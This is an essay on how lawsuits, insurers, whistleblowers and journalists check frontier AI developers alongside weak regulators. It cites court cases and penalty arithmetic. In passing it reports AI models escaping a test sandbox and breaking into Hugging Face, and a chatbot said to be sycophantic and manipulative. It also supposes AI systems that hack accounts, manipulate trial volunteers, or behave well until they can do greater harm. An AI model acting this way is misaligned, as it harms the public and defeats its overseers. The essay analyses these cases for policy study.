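# Courts, insurers, whistleblowers and the press as checks on AI developers

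## The four checks and the regulators they would back up

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face four checks besides regulators: people they injure can sue them, insurers can refuse to cover them, employees can disclose what happens inside the company, and journalists can publish it. These checks attract interest because public regulation of the most capable AI models is new and, in the United States, largely voluntary. The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Most of them are American, and most of the disputes about them arise under American law.

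### Captured regulators and stretched ones

A regulator is a public body that sets and enforces rules for an industry. It can fail in two ways that look much the same from outside, because in both a dangerous product reaches the public and no official stops it.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Bribery is the crude form, but more common causes are lobbying, the hope of a later job in the industry, dependence on the firms for technical information, and political pressure. For example, an aircraft inspector who expects to join the manufacturer in a year or two might accept its test results without repeating the tests. A stretched regulator, by contrast, is willing to act but lacks the staff, expertise, legal powers or time. A food agency with honest inspectors is still stretched if they can reach each plant only once in ten years.

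More money and more engineers would help the food agency, but the aircraft inspectorate might spend the same money on more inspectors who have the same hopes as the current ones. The two kinds of failure also affect the other checks differently. A stretched regulator gains from a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation that turns up facts it could not find itself, and will probably cooperate. A captured one may get in the way, for instance by certifying as safe a product over which injured people later want to sue. In AI the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because the developers know far more about their models than officials do. An agency that has to rely on developers for information can come to see the risks as they do.

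### Who regulates frontier developers in December 2026

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, and federal oversight relies on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". Developers may decline, and officials have no authority to block a launch if they dislike what they find, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according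 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, through which the industry would police its own members, but the draft stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves enforcement to the companies. A company that breaks such a promise may risk little more than embarrassment.

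In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance of passing an AI safety law before the November midterm elections. In *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, Roll Call (2026) cited lawmakers' lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. After the elections, a bipartisan group of lawmakers formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*), but the caucus itself cannot bind developers.

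California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards, and it gives some protection to employees who raise the alarm. The penalties are small. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the statute caps them at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, emphasized liability. Schwarcz and Wolff think the shift towards reporting is wise, because compulsory reports build the record of incidents that insurers and governments lack.

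That defence depends on how much the reports have to cover. Developers must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the notice need not be made public. In July 2026 OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI had no duty to report it. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and a spokesperson said that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. But a California official who wanted to investigate would have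 had no compulsory report to start from, because the state lacked the legal power to require one.

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Congress could displace both state statutes through federal preemption, the rule by which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

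The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of these regimes on paper. Since August 2025 providers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Four months is too short to tell how readily the Commission will use this power.

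### Courts, insurers, insiders and reporters

In a liability case, the victim brings the action. Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm, allows anyone a developer has injured to sue the company. The prospect of damages motivates both victims and their lawyers, who in America often work for a share of the award. The court's most obvious power is to make the company pay. Earlier in the lawsuit, during discovery, each side can also compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. This may reveal internal test results and emails that no regulator ever asked to see. Nearly all of this happens after harm has occurred. The exception is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which a judge can grant before anyone is hurt. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer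 groups asked for something like this in November 2026, when it sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. Judges grant such orders sparingly and generally want proof that harm is likely and that money could not make up for it afterwards.

What a victim must prove depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, the usual standard, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts apply to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The victims would have to show that the containment was inadequate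 only if the standard were negligence. Judges decide what reasonable care requires partly by looking at statutes and safety rules, so they have less guidance when a regulator is idle, though industry standards fill some of the gap. van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap where regulation is missing and a supplement where it exists. They argue that it may be harder for industry to capture, because many courts in many states decide the cases and lobbyists cannot work on them all as they can on a single agency. They would still probably choose the regulator if they could have only one of the two.

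Insurers become involved when a developer, or a business that uses its models, wants cover for the cost of accidents. They have a motive to prevent accidents because they pay the claims. Their power comes from underwriting, which means assessing a risk and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. An insurer can charge a careless company more, demand particular safeguards, or write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy and leaves the company to bear it. It can do this before any harm occurs, when it first issues the policy and at each renewal. Insurance against cyberattacks has been a discouraging precedent, however. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers rely on questionnaires that miss much of the technical detail, and set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so better security earns little discount. Insurers also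 have no power over a company that goes without cover, and developers would have little liability to insure if courts never awarded damages.

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. Whistleblowers usually act from conscience, though some American statutes also offer them a share of any resulting penalties. They cannot compel anyone to act, but they often learn of problems early. An engineer may learn of a failed safety test weeks before a model's release, when neither a victim nor an insurer could know about it. Whistleblowers can therefore act before harm occurs, usually at some risk to their careers. A resignation can also influence lawmakers. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, and according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus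 through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's departure was a large part of their motive. Resigning in protest is a milder act than disclosing wrongdoing, and the researcher had influence only through people with formal power.

Journalists also depend on others to act on what they find, because their only power is to publish. They want readers and a reputation for being first and right. A reporter cannot force a company to hand over documents, so investigating a secretive developer usually requires a source inside it. Publication can come before or after harm, though sources tend to come forward once something has gone wrong. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the story appeared midway through chief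 executive Sam Altman's keynote at OpenAI's developer conference, which must have made it hard to ignore. But the hacks had already happened. If the paper had published soon after the warnings were given, readers would have learned of the danger in time for somebody to press the company about it.

State attorneys general belong partly with the regulators and partly with the courts. They are public officials, elected in most states, with budgets that legislators control, so they can be captured or overstretched like any agency. But they act by suing, so a judge decides the outcome and the defendant faces discovery. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced such a case in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards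 and monitoring. A private plaintiff must show an injury of their own, but Bonta can sue on behalf of the public, which helps when a harm affects many people slightly. His office also enforces SB 53. If an attorney general loses interest, the statute goes unenforced, though private victims keep whatever tort claims they have.

Each of the four checks depends partly on regulators or on another check. Judges draw on regulators' rules, insurers base their prices on what courts are likely to award, and reporters rely on insiders. If AI regulators turn out to be captured or overstretched, which checks would keep working, and what would weaken them?

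## The argument for several checks that fail for different reasons

The argument for having courts, insurers, insiders and reporters work alongside regulators as checks on AI developers has two parts. First, a company that faces several checks has to defeat all of them rather than just one, perhaps by different means and at extra cost. Second, people outside government often know things that officials do not. Scholars developed both ideas without AI in mind, and a leading economic model of the first favours regulators over courts.

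### What it costs to defeat an enforcer

Between 1887 and 1917 the United States went from controlling business mainly through lawsuits to controlling it mainly through regulatory agencies. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) attributes the change to large companies' power to subvert the courts. Subversion here covers bribing or intimidating a judge, but also hiring better lawyers, delaying a trial for years and giving money to an official's political opponents. In the paper's model, a company pays for these things whenever they cost less than the penalty it would otherwise face, so no enforcer can collect a penalty larger than the cost of subversion.

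Subversion weakens courts more than regulators, because courts need larger penalties to make a company take precautions. Suppose that precautions would cost a company $1 million and cut its chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. An inspector who catches missing precautions half the time can make the company take them with a fine of a little over $2 million. A court that applies the negligence standard acts only after an accident, which a careless company has only a 10% chance of causing, so the damages have to exceed $10 million. Under strict liability, the company pays for an accident even if it was careful. Precautions then reduce its chance of paying by only five percentage points, so the damages have to exceed $20 million. If the company could subvert either enforcer for $5 million, it would still take precautions to avoid the inspector's fine, but under either liability rule it would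 skip them and subvert the court if an accident happened.

A company ten times the size needs penalties ten times as large, since its precautions cost ten times as much, but a judge is not necessarily ten times harder to wear down. As companies grow, strict liability fails first and negligence next, and eventually even the inspector's fine (now $20 million) is worth escaping. Glaeser and Shleifer think that American industry around 1900 had outgrown the courts but not yet the regulators. Frontier developers are very large companies, and the worst accidents they might cause would bring very large claims, so the model gives little reason to rely on lawsuits alone.

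The ranking can change, though. Glaeser and Shleifer note that fears about corrupt and intimidated judges faded during the twentieth century while fears about captured regulators grew, and that the country then turned back towards litigation. They also think companies find it much harder to subvert a court when a powerful public body sues than when an injured individual does, which counts in favour of suits by state attorneys general. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, rejects any general ranking, arguing that bias and subversion affect both courts and regulators.

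If neither litigation nor regulation is reliably better, a country may want both. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), the later version of their 2001 article, included this combination among the options it compared. If subverting the court costs a company $5 million and subverting the agency costs another $5 million, the company has to find $10 million. But this works only if the company has to pay twice. In the 2001 model, a company buys its power to hurt officials in advance, much as a country buys arms, and can then use it at no further cost. A company with enough influence over a legislature might weaken both checks with one investment, since legislators set the agency's budget and can pass laws that limit lawsuits.

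Spreading cases over many courts makes capture harder but not impossible. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard it as some protection, but concede that frontier developers may be rich enough to influence the law in several states at once, and that industries have long lobbied for "tort reform", meaning statutes that restrict lawsuits. The argument is also in tension with Glaeser and Shleifer, who care less about the number of targets than about how much is at stake in each. A company would struggle to influence hundreds of courts over hundreds of modest claims, although it might fight even a modest claim hard to avoid a precedent. If it faced one claim for billions, it could concentrate its money and its best lawyers there. The many-courts argument is therefore probably strongest for frequent, moderate harms and weakest for a catastrophe.

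Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue for dividing power among regulators even if those regulators would make secret deals with a company, for example by hiding what they know about its costs in return for a favour. If the government splits the tasks and the monitoring among several such regulators, each has less to offer the company, and the government can prevent secret deals at lower cost. This result depends on the technical assumption that each regulator offers only terms the company would accept regardless of what it is hiding. The model does not directly cover courts and newspapers, which are not regulators dividing up a job. But the reasoning probably carries over, because an official's silence is worth less to a company if a lawyer or a reporter may turn up the same facts.

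### Finding out what officials do not know

Inspecting companies takes more staff than a stretched regulator has. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described a way for Congress to oversee federal agencies with less effort. In a "police patrol", Congress goes looking for wrongdoing, for instance by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and steps in when they do. A legislature that looks idle may therefore be supervising quite efficiently. With AI, official inspections are patrols, while injured people, worried employees and reporters can raise alarms.

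A captured regulator may ignore a warning, so people need somewhere else to take a complaint. A court has to deal with a properly filed claim whatever the agency thinks of it, but someone has to notice the problem first. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a person's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's system it was.

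Companies can also conceal the information that others need to judge their products. Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that when manufacturers do this, tort litigation is sometimes the only way to make products safer. Wagner was answering scholars who objected to "regulation by litigation". An agency may not know that a damning document exists, whereas an injured person's lawyer has a strong reason to look for it in discovery. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, treats discovery as an extension of the power that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have to demand documents. On this view, the prospect of such extensive disclosure deters harm and changes behavior across an industry, including at companies that nobody has sued.

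Lawsuits can also prompt a company to act before officials do. *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, cites a medical journal article which found that the Food and Drug Administration often acts on drug labels several years after the evidence is available. The group argues that the threat of liability pushes manufacturers to protect patients in the meantime.

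But discovery informs the public only if the documents come out. According to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), American companies reacted to the product lawsuits that followed the asbestos cases by campaigning for secrecy, and a lawyer today would have little chance of exposing an industry as Ron Motley did with asbestos. Sealed documents may help a plaintiff win a good settlement without regulators, insurers or reporters learning what they contain. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability may also lead developers to avoid investigating or documenting the risks of their models, for fear of creating records that later help plaintiffs. The threat of lawsuits would then make it harder for everyone else to learn of a danger.

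### Why a shared cause matters more than another check

Suppose each of the four checks misses half of all serious failures by AI developers, and any one check is enough to catch a failure. Nobody has measured the real rates. If the checks miss independently, all four miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, of failures. Engineers use the same arithmetic for backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who imagines a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. With two circuits, the car has no brakes one time in a hundred, and with three, one time in a thousand.

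Now suppose that in a fifth of cases a common cause disables all four checks at once, perhaps because only the developer holds the evidence. Of 1,000 serious failures, the common cause hides 200 from everyone. If each check still misses 500 overall, it must miss 300 of the remaining 800, which is 37.5%. All four together miss about 16 of those 800. Adding the 200 gives 216 in 1,000:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 0.216, or 21.6%

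Each check misses the same share of failures as before, but more than three times as many failures are now missed by all of them. The table shows the share of failures that every check misses, for different numbers of checks, when each check on its own misses half.

| Number of checks | No common cause | Common cause in 10% of cases | Common cause in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
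| 2 | 25% | 27.8% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.9% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 13.5% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

If a common cause makes all the checks miss the same fifth of failures, going from four checks to ten lowers the share that every check misses by only 1.6 percentage points. Keeping four checks but halving the share affected by the common cause lowers the share that every check misses by 8 points. Three independent checks together miss fewer failures than ten that share the larger common cause. Improving the individual checks has the same limit, since four checks that were otherwise perfect would still miss a fifth of failures.

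*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation (Jones, 2025), states that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures in engineered systems. The example above may be too pessimistic, because it attributes 200 of each check's 500 misses, or 40%, to common causes. With Jones's figure, four checks would together miss about 9.8% of failures, which is still more than 1.5 times the figure for independent checks. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers for backups, and avoiding shared power, control or location. The equivalent for checks on AI developers would be for each check to have different funding, different sources of information and different people with the power to shut it down.

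Choosing checks that tend to miss different failures could do better than the 6.25% calculated for independent checks. Two checks that each miss half of all failures would together miss none if each caught exactly what the other missed. Real checks won't fit together that neatly, but there is some reason to expect them to catch different failures. Lawsuits, for instance, work best when a victim can prove a loss, and employees' warnings can cover some of the other cases. The calculation also assumes that any one check can catch a failure without help. If a reporter needs an inside source and then an official willing to act, all three must do their part, so the odds are worse.

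### Whether backups make people careless

People, unlike brake circuits, may make less effort because they believe that others will make up for it. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this "social shirking" in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Many experts had called for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure, partly because of social shirking. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model of this free-riding. Watching for trouble is tiring, so each member of a team does a little less of it when another member joins, and the larger team can end up less reliable than the smaller one. With AI, an agency might skip an inspection because it expects insurers to have looked, while the insurers rely on the agency's approval.

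Sagan also argues that a backup can itself create a common cause of failure. An extra engine can keep an airliner flying if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Regulation could similarly weaken the courts as a check. At present, a developer can use its compliance with the rules as evidence of reasonable care, but it can still lose in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some people want compliance to be a complete defence. If legislatures agreed, weak rules written by a captured agency would also prevent the courts from holding compliant developers liable.

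In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's claims in a computer simulation. Managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but each new guard might be an infiltrator, and the managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed. Security improves at first, then falls back before it reaches the target. Infiltrators make the policy backfire, while shirking wastes effort and worsens the damage infiltrators do. Ghaffarzadegan lacked field data and had to choose the model's assumptions, so the results show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often it holds. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that guards affect one another's performance and thinks the problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety task.

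Guards at a nuclear plant, however, have one employer and generally earn the same whoever stops the intruder. The people behind the four checks on AI developers have different employers and rewards. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages gets nothing from a case that someone else wins. A reporter who suspects that a rival has the same story has a reason to hurry. Glaeser and Shleifer write that early in the twentieth century, national magazines such as *McClure's* did not need the support of local businesses and could flourish by attacking industry. People who profit from finding what others have missed have little reason to assume that someone else has already found it.

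This reply is convincing for lawyers and reporters, less so for insurers, and least so for employees. An insurer may be content to rely on a regulator's inspections if they prevent accidents at no expense to the insurer. An engineer who speaks up bears the consequences personally, while everybody benefits, so someone on a team of fifty may well wait for a colleague to speak up instead. Rewards for whistleblowers would help with this.

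Different rewards don't address Sagan's remaining worry, that people take bigger risks when they believe they have a backup. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had a rubber seal and a second one as a backup. On the cold night before the launch, managers at the rocket's manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient. Other scholars attribute the decision to NASA's rules for accepting risk or to political pressure to launch. But if Sagan is right, a developer might release a model with known problems because it expects an insurer, a regulator or a reporter to notice anything serious in time.

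## The case for liability and what courts can do to AI developers

Liability gives a developer a reason not to leave safety to others, because it has to pay if its model injures people who can prove their case. Liability can also spare officials from having to know which precautions work, as they must when they write a safety rule. A court can make a company pay for harm and leave the company to find out how to prevent it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers are far better placed than regulators to find this out.

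### How a claim reaches a developer

Suppose a user tells an AI model to make money, and the model breaks into strangers' bank accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues use this example of a harm that neither the user nor the developer intended. To win a negligence case, the account holders would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually the easiest element to prove. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, so the account holders need no contract with the developer. To show a breach, they must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not, such as testing whether the model would hack when given a financial goal. For causation, they must show that this precaution would probably have prevented the theft, and that theft was a foreseeable result of omitting it. Damage is the loss they suffered.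 A voter misled by AI-written propaganda probably could not prove damage, because they would have suffered no injury that tort law recognises.

A company cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless, and a court can find a whole industry negligent even if its regulator never objected. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper concludes that voluntary guidance, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry weight in court without a statute making it compulsory.

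Causation is harder to prove when a criminal misuses the model. Courts now tend to excuse the company only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and developers have publicly predicted many kinds of misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that "foreseeability" is flexible, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for crimes they could easily foresee. Courts in different states may well reach different answers about AI.

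Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The product liability claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design, and that it failed to warn users about known dangers. Such claims are often called strict liability claims, but comparing a design with a safer alternative is much like asking whether the designer was careful. The claims also depend on whether software counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had usually held that it did not, unless it was part of a physical object.

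True strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Judges consider how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Training frontier models might qualify, since few companies do it and the risks could be very large, but courts rarely add new activities to this category. They also tend not to apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. It would therefore fit a model that escapes during testing better than one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. A model that customers use on the developer's computers falls in between.

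A state can also sue over a public nuisance, which Florida defines as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. The state can ask for money and an order to end the nuisance without proving each resident's injury separately. Judges disagree about how far public nuisance law extends to lawful products. In 2021, for example, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

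Courts can grant injunctions quickly when the request is narrow. In April a woman sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The case concerned one account, which OpenAI had already suspended. An order to stop developing models would cost a company billions and require the judge to weigh disputed forecasts of danger.

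### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil thinks courts examine too little of what a developer does when they apply negligence law. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would probably check whether a developer had run the standard tests before releasing a model, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Since nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice and still expose the public to a serious risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for any resulting harm regardless of the care it took, so it might hold a model back until safety methods improved.

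The tugboat case is a partial answer to Weil, because it shows that courts can demand more than the industry's usual practice. But the cargo owners could point to a radio, which was cheap and available. Weil's argument is strongest when no known precaution would have prevented the harm, because victims of an AI system then have nothing comparable to point to.

Critics worry that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the expected damages. This reply is incomplete because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note, AI may benefit many people who never pay the developer. For example, a developer might earn a modest fee from a model that helped discover a drug, while patients gained far more. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back systems worth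 having. This worry is weaker for catastrophes, because no company would pay for all the harm.

### Defendants that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Even rich companies can be judgment-proof. A firm worth $100 billion loses everything if it causes $100 billion of harm and loses no more if it causes $1 trillion, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to avoid the larger harm. Judges also sometimes limit awards that seem unfairly large, which further lowers the most a company can expect to pay.

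In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily, died by suicide. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar suits on undisclosed terms. That October Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company reported that a bidder had offered just over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

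American bankruptcy law generally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Anyone with an unpaid claim must join its other creditors, and secured lenders are paid first. The buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets free of most old claims, so a chatbot can outlast the company that owes compensation for it. Character.AI says that its service will keep running. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but families who had not yet settled must now seek compensation mainly from the sale proceeds or from a richer defendant such as Google.

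Frontier developers have much more to lose. Florida puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion. But most of that value reflects profits investors expect in the future, and a catastrophe could destroy it before any victim collected damages.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when an accident reveals it, even if the accident is small. He imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a drug trial. The system struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither its makers nor its users wanted it to deceive anyone. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far greater damage. Weil would therefore have the company compensate the injured volunteers and also pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter, for the larger risk.

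A worked example shows how much this would take. A firm worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm:

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected payment: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

If a precaution costing $500 million would remove the risk, the firm should take it, because it would save society $1 billion on average. But it would save the firm only $100 million, so a firm that cared only about money would skip it. The gap between expected harm and expected payment is $900 million. If the same carelessness also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a near miss whose victims can sue, an extra $9 billion in damages after each near miss would close the gap, since 0.1 × $9 billion is $900 million. The firm would then save $1 billion on average by spending $500 million on the precaution.

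The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what a company could insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks. If there were ten in the example instead of 100, the firm would owe an extra $90 billion after a near miss, nearly everything it has.

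American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the firm could owe the $9 billion in punitive damages that the example requires only if the near miss had caused $1 billion of compensable harm. If it had caused $50 million, the limit would be $450 million, a twentieth of the required amount.

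| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Extra damages needed | Compensable harm needed at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | $45 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | $180 billion | $20 billion |

The nine-to-one figure is not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions, which resembles Weil's near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Most states also reserve punitive damages for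 at least reckless conduct, while Weil's argument applies to careful developers too. Under current law, courts therefore probably could not make awards as large as the proposal requires.

A legislature could instead create a civil penalty for near misses, which the state would collect. This would avoid the rules about compensating one plaintiff and punishing for harm to others, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. But legislators would have to pass the penalty and officials would have to enforce it, which is a weakness in a remedy meant to work when regulators fail. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. A company facing an extra $9 billion would also have a strong reason to hide near misses or, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests, to spend heavily on defeating the court.

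### The lawsuits under way

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. A judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate the California cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, including five that concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

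Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families mostly claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that they are challenging design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

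Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a ten-count case on 1 June 2026. The suit also names chief executive Sam Altman personally. Personal liability could matter to an executive who would otherwise lose only shares if the company failed. Florida also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. If a court counted 10,000 users as separate violations, the penalty could reach $100 million, far more than California's statute on frontier models allows. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reported that Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation in April.

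In September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to halt OpenAI's model development. OpenAI responded by offering to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). A judge might find that persuasive, since stopping one developer would leave its competitors free to continue.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared the same lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California brought its own case in November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The eight October cases and Florida's will put many of the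 same claims before nine state courts at once. OpenAI would have to persuade nine judges, which gives the arrangement some of the strength of independent checks, but a mistake by the shared lawyers could damage eight of the cases. Florida's complaint also lists lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, so even an overstretched attorney general can take on a large company by hiring help.

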